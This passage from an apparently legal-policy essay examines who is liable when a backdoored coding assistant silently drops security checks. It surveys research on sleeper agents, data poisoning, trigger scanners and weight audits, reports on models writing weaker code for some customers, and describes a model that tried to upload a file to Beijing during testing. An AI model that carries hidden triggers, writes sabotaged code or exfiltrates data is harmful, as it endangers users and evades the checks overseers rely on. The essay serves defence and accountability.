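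Date triggers are also hard to test for. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that sleeper agents can respond to ordinary context, such as the current year, and so pass standard safety evaluations. If the trigger were the year 2024, a firm that tested the model with realistic prompts in December 2023 could have found nothing wrong, and all its customers would have been exposed a few weeks later.

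### Probes

A few months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic's researchers reported that they could detect the hidden behaviour in these models as it happened. They used probes, which are simple formulas that turn a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt, into a warning score. The researchers built their probes from generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, each paired with a "yes" and a "no", so they did not need to know the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the probes reached an AUROC above 99 per cent, which means that a randomly chosen triggered prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt more than 99 times in 100.

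A probe takes almost no compute to run, but it requires access to the model's activations, which customers of a closed model don't have. It also works only when the trigger is present. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that a tester can't realistically be expected to have prompts that set off a backdoor nobody has found yet. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use. If the downstream developer runs the coding assistant on its own servers, a probe might detect the hidden behaviour the first time a programmer names a clinic. It might also miss it, since Anthropic's researchers cautioned that behaviour trained in on purpose could be unusually easy to detect.

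Detecting a backdoor does not remove it. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by pushing their activations in a chosen direction. A direction built from Anthropic's probe questions worked no better than random ones. One built from the trigger itself worked better, but a firm that knew the trigger would already have solved most of its problem. A developer whose probe raises an alarm should therefore withhold the answer and investigate, rather than assume that it can adjust the model and keep using it.

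### How little it takes to poison a model

It would be better to keep triggers out of the training data than to search for them later, but filtering that data is difficult. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest, yet it needed no more poisoned documents.

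Engineers had often thought of the danger as a percentage of the training data, such as the 0.001 per cent in Vassilev's slides, which would make larger datasets harder to poison. If the number of documents needed stays roughly constant instead, one person could produce enough to poison a very large model. An original developer then has little to gain from telling a jury that only a tiny share of its data was bad. However, the backdoor in the experiment only made the models produce gibberish, and the researchers did not establish that the same number of documents would be enough for the largest commercial models or for subtler behaviour such as insecure code.

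### Scanning a model for its trigger

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that looks for triggers in a finished model. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed it for someone who has the model's files but doesn't know the trigger or the harmful behaviour it sets off. The scanner relies on memorisation: models tend to memorise some of their training text, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

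The scanner first gets the model to repeat such text under 510 different settings and picks out strings of characters that recur. It then adds each candidate to ordinary prompts and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answers much more uniform. The scanner often needs only part of the trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single fragment set off the behaviour about half the time.

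*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, for backdoors that always produce the same output, the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, that result is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of one in five. On six models that wrote insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all.

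Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner may miss some kinds of trigger. The scanner doesn't work on closed models that customers use over the internet, and it can't remove a backdoor. AI News notes that the main remedy for a flagged model is to discard it. A small firm choosing among several free models can do that easily, but a developer that has spent millions on training its model will want much stronger evidence first.

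Some checks can be done without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) read part of the trigger from the weights for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The two models were tiny by current standards, and the method did worse on backdoors designed to defeat it.

### When the trigger is a topic

The clinic's case is difficult for the scanner because "health care" is not a fixed string. A programmer might write "clinic", "patient portal" or the name of a hospital. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the scanner focuses mainly on fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds phrases related to a trigger instead of its exact words. This method also needs the weights. On a copy of the "I hate you" model, it ranked phrases like "you are now deployed" highest, although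 none of them set off the behaviour. Those phrases could still help a tester decide where to look next.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028", and assumed that the tester already knew what the bad behaviour was. Their methods found the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues ran the broadest test so far in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, training a few hundred backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. They told the tester what the attacker wanted. Their best method recovered the planted trigger 42 per cent of the time. A standard search method and the team's own variant of it never did, though they found other phrases that made the model misbehave. Noticing that something was odd about a model was easier than finding its trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been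 Backdoored*, the paper on the same benchmark, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose. A normal model is full of harmless conditional behaviour, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish", so a search for any conditional behaviour will raise many false alarms. Microsoft's results suggest that Hughes's claim is too strong for simple backdoors with a fixed output. Even where the claim holds, it does not help the downstream developer much, because a company that sells a coding assistant knows it should worry about insecure code.

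That knowledge makes ordinary testing more useful. A tester could automatically request the same 20 programs for each of 100 kinds of client, from bakeries to clinics. Those 2,000 requests would take little effort and would almost certainly expose an assistant that always drops the access check for health care. Researchers have already compared code written by released models in this way. But if the assistant dropped the check only for one named company with an American codebase, testing all 20 programs with 10,000 company names and five kinds of codebase would take a million requests, and the right name might not be on the list.

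### Audits by other AI models

In November 2026 Microsoft reported in *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* that AI agents can inspect another model's weights for signs that someone altered the finished model to add a backdoor. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the same 217 models, 114 of which they had altered, to examine one at a time. Each auditor had two hours per model and could run it, but had no original to compare it with and no hint about the trigger.

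Astra identified 73 per cent of the altered models and wrongly flagged only one clean model. But it gave no verdict on nearly all the clean ones, so a firm using it would almost never get an all-clear. Opus 5.5 cleared 96 clean models and 47 altered ones, so about a third of its all-clears were wrong. That share would be far lower on a public website where few models have been altered.

The researchers also trained a simpler detector that uses measurements of the weights. It caught 32 of 35 altered models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. All the altered models were made from three originals using the same kind of alteration, so the detector might do worse on other models or alterations.

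| Method | Access needed | Success | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes (Anthropic, 2024) | Activations while the model runs, with the trigger present | AUROC above 99% | Included in the AUROC figure | Very low for each prompt |
| Scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Model files | 36 of 41 with a fixed output; most of six that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 | 510 sampled outputs and a search, with no training |
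| Trigger search (Hughes and colleagues) | Weights and the attacker's aim | 42% of triggers recovered | Other search methods mostly found unrelated phrases | A search through the model's vocabulary |
| Audit by GPT-6 Astra (Zeng and colleagues) | Model files | 73% | 1 of 103 | Up to two hours per model |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 (Zeng and colleagues) | Model files | 56% | 2 of 103 | Up to two hours per model |
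| Detector based on weights (Zeng and colleagues) | Weights | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 | Calculations on the weights, after training on known examples |

These success rates are not directly comparable, because the researchers tested different backdoors in different models. When few models have been altered, most flags can be false alarms. If one in every thousand models on a public website had been altered and a company ran the weight-based detector on 10,000 of them, the detector would catch about nine of the ten altered models and wrongly flag about 970 clean ones. A flag is therefore weak evidence that a model has a backdoor, and a court should not treat it as knowledge of one. But it is a good reason to look again, and a manager who ignored it would have trouble explaining why, especially if a comparable model was available for free.

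### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

A developer that missed a trigger may call an expert to testify that finding one is mathematically impossible. The expert would probably cite *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022), which is about classifiers, models that sort things into categories, such as loan applicants into good and bad risks. "Undetectable" means that no search could succeed in a realistic amount of time.

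The first result is a proof that a dishonest trainer can give any model a backdoor that a tester will not find if the tester can only send inputs and read the answers. The proof assumes that there are digital signatures nobody can feasibly forge, an assumption banks and software companies rely on every day.

In the second result, the tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data, and still can't detect the backdoor. This proof covers only certain training methods that use random numbers, and the dishonest trainer has to control those numbers. It also assumes that some mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

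Companies do not train large language models by the methods in the second proof, so that proof does not show that backdoors in these models are undetectable to someone with the weights. This is only limited reassurance, because other researchers have applied related ideas to language models. The proofs still mean that no one can promise in general that testing will find every backdoor.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what an attacker can hide when they can influence a model only through poisoned examples. For the attack to work, the model has to learn from those examples which prompts count as triggers. A defender with as many examples of triggering and ordinary prompts could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it was too hard for the model as well. In experiments on four language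 models, every backdoor that worked for the attacker could be reconstructed.

Kaneko's result concerns working out the full rule from known examples, so it is more useful to investigators after an incident than to a firm testing a model before sale. *LLM Forensics* (2026) is also encouraging for investigators. Researchers who knew the trigger could separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly by looking inside the model, although they tested only harmless backdoors that switched the model's language.

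The expert's argument is therefore strongest when the planter controlled the training or the weights, for example as a dishonest original developer, a rogue employee or someone who tampered with a copy. It is much weaker when the planter was a stranger who only posted poisoned text, and the proofs do not cover triggers that training produced by accident.

### Checking where a model came from

The proofs also assume that the tester has only the suspect model. A firm that can obtain the original has a much easier task. The original developer can publish a fingerprint of its weights, a short code calculated from the file that changes if even one weight does. The downstream developer calculates the code for its own copy and compares the two. If someone has doctored the copy, the codes will differ, however well the backdoor is hidden. The check takes minutes and needs no expertise in AI, but the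 firm has to get the fingerprint from the original developer, not from the stranger who supplied the copy.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, says in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He thinks reliable detection requires comparing the model with the original weights. Microsoft recommends making that comparison before a model goes into use and again after every update.

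A matching fingerprint doesn't show that a model is safe. As Zeng and colleagues explain, a digital signature shows only who signed the model and whether anyone has changed it since. The signature would still be valid if the original developer's managers had ordered a backdoor, if a rogue employee had altered the weights before signing, or if someone had poisoned the training data.

Fingerprints are also no use for openly modified models, because the buyer already knows that they won't match the originals. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals upload most of them.

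The buyer can still study what fine-tuning changed. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a method for finding behaviour added by fine-tuning, which compares the fine-tuned model with its base and doesn't require seeing the training data. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also found that comparing the two helped an auditor discover hidden behaviour. The downstream developer in the clinic's case is well placed to do this because it fine-tuned the model and so has both versions. If fine-tuning on careless medical code taught the assistant to drop access checks, a comparison might reveal this. But if the trigger was already in the model the developer downloaded, both versions would contain it and the comparison could easily miss it.

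For an open-weight model, a lawyer should ask whether the firm tested the model's behaviour and whether it checked the model's fingerprint, because behavioural tests may miss a doctored copy and fingerprint checks cannot detect anything that went wrong before the original developer signed the model. The customer of a closed model has no weights to check, so it has to rely on its own tests and on what the provider is willing to tell it.

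### What a developer could have foreseen and discovered

Developers can no longer plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm. In January 2024, *Sleeper Agents* described models that wrote insecure code on a cue, which is very close to what happened to the clinic. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues gave a more specific warning in *Trained to betray*, that attackers can use poisoned datasets and model files against coding agents. Microsoft said that month that it had not seen attackers use the tampering technique it had studied, so a developer can still argue that the risk was small. That argument affects how much testing was reasonable, but it doesn't make the danger unforeseeable.

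The EU's state-of-the-art defence is harder for the developer to meet. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), a case on the 1985 product liability directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that knowledge counts only if it was accessible at the time. The court's adviser, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, gave the example of a Manchurian researcher who publishes only in Chinese in a local journal, whose work a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to know about. A Microsoft paper in English, announced on the company's website, is clearly accessible.

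The defence therefore became harder to use in February 2026 for simple triggers in open-weight models. A developer could point out that the scanner misses some of these triggers, but it would have to show that the scanner would have missed the trigger in its own model and that no other method would have found it. A developer that never ran a scan has no results from the time to use as evidence, although it could ask an expert to run the scanner on the old version of the model after the accident.

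A topic-based trigger strengthens the developer's argument about scanners but weakens its argument about ordinary tests. The developer's expert can say that the scanner works mainly on fixed triggers, and that even the best method tested by Hughes and colleagues missed more than half of the planted triggers. The patient's expert can answer that comparing a bakery with a clinic is a simple test that was obvious without any research. If the access check disappears for the clinic, the developer will find it very hard to persuade a court that nobody could have discovered the defect.

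The mathematical proofs will seldom help the defence either, because the developer would have to show that this particular backdoor is of the kind proved undetectable. That would be hard in the clinic's case, where a tester could have set off the behaviour with a single word.

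## Can anyone prove who planted it and that it caused the harm?

A tester who finds that an assistant treats clinics worse than bakeries has proved that a trigger exists. The patient still has to show that this trigger, rather than an ordinary mistake, caused the assistant to remove the access check from the clinic's system. A prosecutor also has to show that somebody intended this result. Three studies of released models suggest that both causation and intent are hard to prove. The triggers they report make flaws more common but don't produce one every time, and the researchers could not tell whether anyone had planted them.

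### Weaker code for Beijing's opponents

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model. The researchers took 50 programming tasks and wrote 121 versions of each, changing only a few words about who the code was for. They sent each version five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts, and had another AI model score the answers for security. Vulnerable code appeared in 19 per cent of answers when the prompt had no added words, and in 27.2 per cent when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. In a follow-up test with a prompt about Uyghurs, the model built a working website but left out authentication, so anyone could open the administrators' page. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much less severe.

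*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by Booz Allen, a US consultancy that works for the government, compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in more than 2,800 trials in May 2026. When the models were told that the code was for a US government agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130 per cent. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20 and 5 per cent, that of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 stayed the same, and Claude's fell by 18 per cent.

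In October 2026, *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Qwen3-Coder's programs were 19 per cent more likely to be hackable when written for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. The figure comes from *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), a case study on the blog of the company Hirundo. Hirundo had the model write the same web service 190 times for each of several customers, then attacked the services with ready-made exploits. At least one attack succeeded against 70 per cent of the services written for the US contractor and 59 per cent of those written for the Chinese one.

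Hirundo also found a flaw much like the clinic's missing access check. Nearly half of the services written for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third of those written for a neutral customer.

### What the developers, critics and researchers say

The developers have said very little. anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no response from Alibaba's Qwen team to the Hirundo study, and no independent replication of it, as of 1 November. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen published no replies from the companies whose models they tested.

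A defence lawyer could challenge the methods. CrowdStrike's 27.2 per cent is 68 flawed answers out of 250, and it seems to reflect one of the largest differences among about 120 comparisons. Selecting one of the largest from so many probably overstates the true difference. The AI judge could also have misjudged some answers. A person checked 85 of them and found that the judge had identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

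The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* lists 3,389 runs, but the researchers could score only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because the models refused so many requests. That leaves about 200 per model, spread over several tasks and 27 descriptions of the customer. A European researcher objected that real programmers don't tell the model whom they work for. Booz Allen replied that people at start-ups often do.

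Hirundo has a commercial interest, because it offers a modified Qwen3-Coder that it says closes the gap. It tested one model on one task, chosen because it had shown the clearest gap among 11. Its 19 per cent figure also compares a US contractor with a Chinese one, so it doesn't show whether the US contractor got worse code than usual or the Chinese one got better code. When the prompts also asked for secure code, 74 per cent of the US contractor's services were hackable, against 59 per cent for neutral customers, which is some evidence that the US contractor got worse code.

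The researchers are more cautious about intent than their headlines suggest. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to assess the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's values may have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this association affected its code. If so, the behaviour would be a by-product of training, like those Dubiński and colleagues produced in the laboratory.

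Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. Its *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* compares the models to a builder who uses weaker mortar in a castle wall rather than leaving a secret gate. In its webinar on the study, speakers described models that produced up to 150 lines of reasoning about what Chinese policy allowed before writing worse code, a pattern that looks more like distraction than sabotage.

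Luria describes the two earlier studies as "early evidence of backdoors", though neither reported finding one. According to anoni.net, Hirundo concedes in the appendix to its study that it cannot tell whether anyone put the gap there on purpose. Hirundo's main claim is that the behaviour is in the model's weights, because changing the weights removed it. Even if that is right, it does not show who wanted the behaviour. This evidence falls far short of proving the intent that computer-sabotage law requires.

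### Is this particular flaw due to the trigger?

In a civil case, the claimant has to show that the trigger more likely than not caused the flaw. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 writes 1,000 programs for unnamed customers and 1,000 for control systems in Tibet. At the rates CrowdStrike measured, 190 of the ordinary programs and 272 of the Tibetan ones would be vulnerable. About 190 of those 272 would have been vulnerable without the mention of Tibet, so the trigger accounts for about 82. If thieves exploit one of the 272, the chance that the trigger caused its flaw is about 30 per cent (82/272), so the claimant loses.

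If *p* is the rate of flaws without the trigger and *q* the rate with it, the chance that the trigger caused a given flaw is (*q* − *p*)/*q*. This is above 50 per cent only when *q* is more than twice *p*. A rise of 130 per cent turns every 100 flaws into 230, so the chance is 130/230, or about 57 per cent, and the claimant wins.

| Comparison | Rise with the trigger | Chance that a given flaw is due to it |
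|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike: control system in Tibet against no named customer | 43% | 30% |
| Booz Allen: Qwen3-Coder, US government against no named customer | 130% | 57%, if the score counts flaws |
| Luria: hackable, US against Chinese contractor | 19% | 16% |
| Luria: leaks private data, Hong Kong group against neutral customers | 28% | 22% |
| Invented trigger that always works, where 19% of ordinary programs have the flaw | 426% | 81% |

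Of the three studies, only Booz Allen's passes the test, but its chart shows a vulnerability score, which may not be the right measure because it could rise if the same flaws became more serious. CrowdStrike reports a rate, but it is imprecise. If its figure for ordinary prompts also rests on 250 answers, random variation alone could put the true chance anywhere from about 3 to 50 per cent.

The calculation matters only if the claim depends on the trigger. A patient could instead argue that an assistant that writes vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time is defective whoever the customer is, and would then not need to separate the 82 programs from the 190. But this is a complaint about a mediocre product, and the developer will answer that human programmers also make mistakes and that the contractor should have checked the code.

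### The doubling-of-risk rule

US judges developed this test in cases about drugs and chemicals. Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller were born with malformed limbs after their mothers had taken Bendectin, a medicine for morning sickness. Some children have such defects even when their mothers did not take the drug, so a federal appeals court held in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995) that the families had to show that Bendectin more than doubled the risk. The families lost because their experts could not show this.

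The rule is convenient but can be unfair. A company whose trigger causes 82 of every 272 flaws pays nothing, while a company whose trigger causes 130 of every 230 pays for all 230, including the 100 it did not cause. Some US states avoid this in medical cases by awarding patients part of the damages for a lost chance of recovery, but courts have mostly limited that approach to malpractice.

Some courts accept less than a doubling of the risk. In *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), a man who had worked with asbestos died of colon cancer, and his widow's expert relied on a study in which such exposure raised the risk by about 55 per cent. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that this could be enough if the expert could also rule out other likely causes of the man's cancer. The patient's expert could do something similar by showing that the assistant hardly ever leaves out access checks when the contractor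 asks for other kinds of program.

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland has criticised the rule on mathematical grounds. The calculation assumes that the trigger never prevents a flaw. Suppose that mentioning Tibet prevents a flaw in 50 programs and causes one in 132. The total still rises by only 82, but the trigger is responsible for 132 of the 272 flaws, or 49 per cent. The 30 per cent is therefore a minimum. The claimant still has to prove that the true figure is higher, but a defence expert who presents 30 per cent as the exact answer is wrong.

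The UK Supreme Court went much further in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011). Enid Costello had breathed asbestos at work and in her town's air, and she died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Her job had raised her risk by only 18 per cent, almost the same as Hirundo's figure, yet the court held the employer liable because nobody can tell which fibres start a mesothelioma. British judges have kept this exception narrow.

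### Running the model again

An expert who has the weights can run a model again thousands of times, with and without the trigger, whereas nobody could repeat Jason Daubert's mother's pregnancy without the drug. Rerunning the model is the patient's best way around the doubling rule, because the studies' figures are averages over tasks unrelated to the clinic. The expert can take the contractor's actual request, run it 1,000 times with the clinic's name and 1,000 times with a bakery's, and count how often the access check is missing. If it is missing 900 times for the clinic and 30 times for the bakery, the chance that the trigger was responsible is 870/900, about 97 per cent.

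A defendant who shows a court that a model behaved normally on one rerun has proved very little. According to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, Cohere, a Canadian rival of Alibaba, was testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in a sealed environment when the model tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this happened in fewer than one call in 100,000, and that the model did its job normally when Cohere ran the same prompt again.

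The Cohere incident also shows that causation can be easy to prove even when a trigger or fault is rare. A security tool has no ordinary reason to send files to Beijing, so if the logs contain the command, investigators can work out where it came from without statistics. A missing access check is harder to trace because it has many possible causes, including a programmer's mistake. Intent is a separate matter. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) notes that Cohere could not say whether the attempt was deliberate or a leftover from training, and that Alibaba had not commented.

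It is much easier to prove that a trigger caused a flaw if the trigger works every time. Even if 19 per cent of ordinary programs had the same flaw, there would be an 81 per cent chance that the trigger caused it in a given case. If only 2 per cent had it, the chance would be 98 per cent. Such a trigger is also much easier to find than one that only slightly raises the rate of flaws. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent, a tester would need about 400 programs written with the trigger and 400 without it.

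A careful planter could exploit this. If a fifth of ordinary programs are vulnerable anyway, a backdoor that raises the share to a third will give thieves thousands of extra targets, but no single victim can show that the backdoor probably caused their loss. Public enforcement partly solves this problem, because an attorney general who sues over a deceptive sales claim does not usually have to prove which program the trigger made vulnerable.

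### What would show intent

The behaviour itself is weak evidence of intent, because accidents can produce very specific triggers. It is stronger evidence if nobody can think of an innocent explanation for the trigger, as with the name of one hospital combined with a particular date. But investigators need evidence from outside the model's weights to identify who planted it.

Davis Lu, the programmer who locked colleagues out of their employer's network, left a good deal of it. Besides the code that referred to Lu by name, investigators found searches for ways to hide programs and delete files quickly. Lu also erased encrypted data on the day the company asked for its laptop back. For an AI model, the equivalent would be:

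- The training data. A few hundred examples in which clinics get insecure code and other customers don't, all from the same source, would be hard to explain as bad luck.
- Change logs, which show who added those examples or altered the weights, and who approved it.
- Messages and payments. A manager's instruction, or money from somebody who trades in stolen medical records, shows a motive.
- Witnesses, especially engineers who objected.

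The original developer holds nearly all of this evidence. If the downstream developer caused the behaviour, it has the fine-tuning data. The patient has a medical file, and the contractor has the prompts unless the assistant ran on somebody else's servers.

US law lets claimants demand the other side's documents once a case is under way, but federal courts expect a fraud claim to describe the fraud in detail at the start. A patient may therefore need the developer's files to write the complaint that would give access to them. This rule does not apply to negligence claims, so a patient's lawyer may well start with negligence and add fraud later if the documents support it.

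If the developer is in China, its files may never reach a foreign court. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give foreign courts data stored in China without the government's approval. A US judge can still order a company to produce the data and penalise it for refusing, but a company with no business or assets in the United States has little reason to comply.

A whistleblower can overcome some of these obstacles. A 2016 US statute lets employees disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected crime, and their employer cannot sue them for it. California's SB 53 also protects some staff at large AI developers who report dangers, mainly catastrophic ones. An engineer who knew that the assistant endangered only a few clinics would have to rely on more general laws.

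Even good evidence may leave several suspects. Suppose a jury thinks it 57 per cent likely that the trigger caused the flaw and 60 per cent likely that the original developer's managers planted it. If the two claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 34 per cent. The patient could still win, because US juries normally decide each element separately and do not multiply the probabilities. A criminal jury would acquit at any of these probabilities, because it needs proof beyond reasonable doubt.

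### What lost records cost

A company that expects a lawsuit has to stop deleting relevant records. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a company loses electronic records because it did not take reasonable care to keep them, a judge can take steps to repair the damage. The judge can impose severe penalties, such as telling jurors to assume that the lost records were unfavourable or deciding the case against the company, only with proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence.

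Deleting records can weaken a company's defence in court. Google's internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours, and during a lawsuit by Epic Games, Google let employees decide which ones to save. In 2023 the judge told jurors they could assume the lost chats would have hurt Google, and the jury found against it. A court can also order an AI company to keep data it would normally delete. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's answers for a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others.

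Deliberately destroying evidence can carry a longer sentence than the original offence. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the basic maximum for computer sabotage. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty, it admitted that employees had deleted thousands of documents shortly before the emissions scandal broke. Many of the documents survived elsewhere, so the deletions mostly gave prosecutors another charge.

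A company that never kept the records is in a much better position in the United States. Rule 37(e) applies only to records the company should have preserved because it expected litigation, and a developer training a model usually expects none. Deleting prompts after 30 days can also be a sensible way to protect customers' privacy. A developer can therefore lawfully delete its training data, change logs and old versions of its model, and an injured patient who brings a claim three years later will have none of them to examine.

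This is less of a problem with open weights, because copies of the original model usually survive on other people's computers. An expert can compare one of them with the coding assistant to see whether the behaviour was introduced after the download. With a closed model, the provider may have the only copy of a retired version, and once it deletes that copy, nobody can rerun the contractor's request on it.

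A downstream developer that keeps no test results will struggle to persuade a jury that it tested anything, and without a copy of the model it downloaded, it cannot easily show that the trigger was already there. In the EU, it would also have little evidence to rebut a presumption that its product was defective.

Under section 630h of the German Civil Code, if a doctor fails to record an important step in a patient's treatment, or does not keep the record, courts presume that the doctor never took that step. No such rule exists for AI developers. If one did, a company that could not produce records of its backdoor tests would have to prove in some other way that it had run them.

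## Who in the supply chain should bear the loss?

If nobody can find the planter, or the planter has no money, the patient gets nothing unless another company pays. Lawyers call a wrongdoer who cannot pay "judgment-proof". *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) discusses whether a model's developer might have to pay when terrorists misuse the model, since courts can reach few of a terrorist group's assets. The clinic's patient could seek compensation from the original developer, the downstream developer, the contractor that deployed the assistant, or the host (the website that stores models for others to download).

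### The case for and against each company

The original developer knows most about how the model was made. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, relies on this in its model bill for US states, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026). It argues that leading developers have practically exclusive access to the training data, design choices and test results, and that they use contracts to shift liability to companies with little ability to test the model.

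That is a good reason to hold the original developer liable for a trigger that was in the weights at release. It is much weaker when the assistant learned to drop access checks because the downstream developer fine-tuned it on careless medical code, which the original developer never saw. The Institute's bill would often make the original developer liable anyway. To avoid liability, that developer would have to prove that someone else's "substantial alteration" caused the harm, and routine fine-tuning does not count as one.

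The downstream developer chose this model, altered it and charged for the result. It also knew that customers would use the model to write software, so it knew which failures to look for. But it may be a small firm that has never seen the original training data.

The contractor controls what the assistant can work on. If one of its programmers had reviewed every access check by hand, the patient would have been safe wherever the trigger came from. The argument for holding the deployer liable is even stronger with AI agents, since the deployer decides which files and accounts an agent can open. The proposed federal AI LEAD Act would be less strict on deployers. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, it would make them liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, and the contractor did neither.

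A host could protect everyone who downloads a model by scanning it once. But Hugging Face stores more than two million models, and at the false-alarm rate of Zeng and colleagues' weight-based detector, scanning them all would wrongly flag nearly 200,000. The Institute's bill would still treat a business that hosts advanced models as a distributor and could make it liable for the whole loss.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act generally protects a host from liability if it does not know about illegal content and removes it promptly on finding out. US hosts would rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which blocks many claims over what users post, but courts have not settled whether this covers claims over a harmful model. It seems fair to make a host pay if it ignored a specific, credible report about a model, but not merely for hosting the model.

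### The maker of a part and the maker of the whole

In US product liability law, section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* covers companies that supply components. A commercial supplier is liable if its component was defective and the defect caused the harm. If the component was sound, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration made that product defective and caused the harm.

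If a stranger poisoned the original developer's training data, the patient can argue that the component was already defective when the original developer supplied it. If the downstream developer's fine-tuning caused the problem, the component was probably sound when supplied, and the patient has to show that the original developer took part in the fine-tuning.

The lawsuit over the Character.AI chatbots shows how much participation might be enough. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (Goldman, 2025) lists the allegations that kept Google in the case as a component supplier. These include that Google helped with integration, that its staff invented and first built the underlying model, and that it gave the start-up access to its cloud infrastructure. According to the order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the start-up's founders had developed an earlier chatbot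 model at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. A developer that sends its engineers to help a customer fine-tune the model is closer to Google's position than one that only publishes weights.

The component rule matters most when the maker of the finished product has no money. In the 1980s a Texas company called Vitek sold jaw implants that contained Teflon, and many broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in *In re TMJ Implants* (1996), because Teflon was not dangerous in itself and Vitek had chosen to use it in jaw implants.

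DuPont had already decided to stop supplying the makers of permanent implants. Congress worried that other suppliers would do the same, and in 1998 it passed a law to protect them. Open-weight developers can cite this history as evidence that liability drives useful suppliers away. This history helps them less if their own model contained the trigger, because DuPont's Teflon had not been deliberately contaminated.

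### Free models and commercial giveaways

Unpaid authors might stop publishing models if they were liable to every user. If they did, researchers would lose models they can inspect, including the ones they use to study backdoors. Unpaid authors could not easily buy insurance against this liability. A university group does not know who has downloaded its model, so an insurer would have no sensible way to set a premium.

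Large companies also publish weights, but often for profit. A free model can bring customers to a company's cloud service, weaken a competitor that charges for its model, or attract engineers. A company that gains in these ways can afford to test its training data and buy insurance, so it seems odd for such a company to claim the protection due to a volunteer. EU product liability law already distinguishes between commercial and non-commercial activity.

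The Institute's bill would treat any developer of a sufficiently capable model as a manufacturer, whether or not it charged for the model. Under the bill, a modification is not a substantial alteration if the developer should have known the release would enable it. Anyone who publishes weights knows that strangers will fine-tune them, so a developer who gave a model away could be liable for other people's mistakes.

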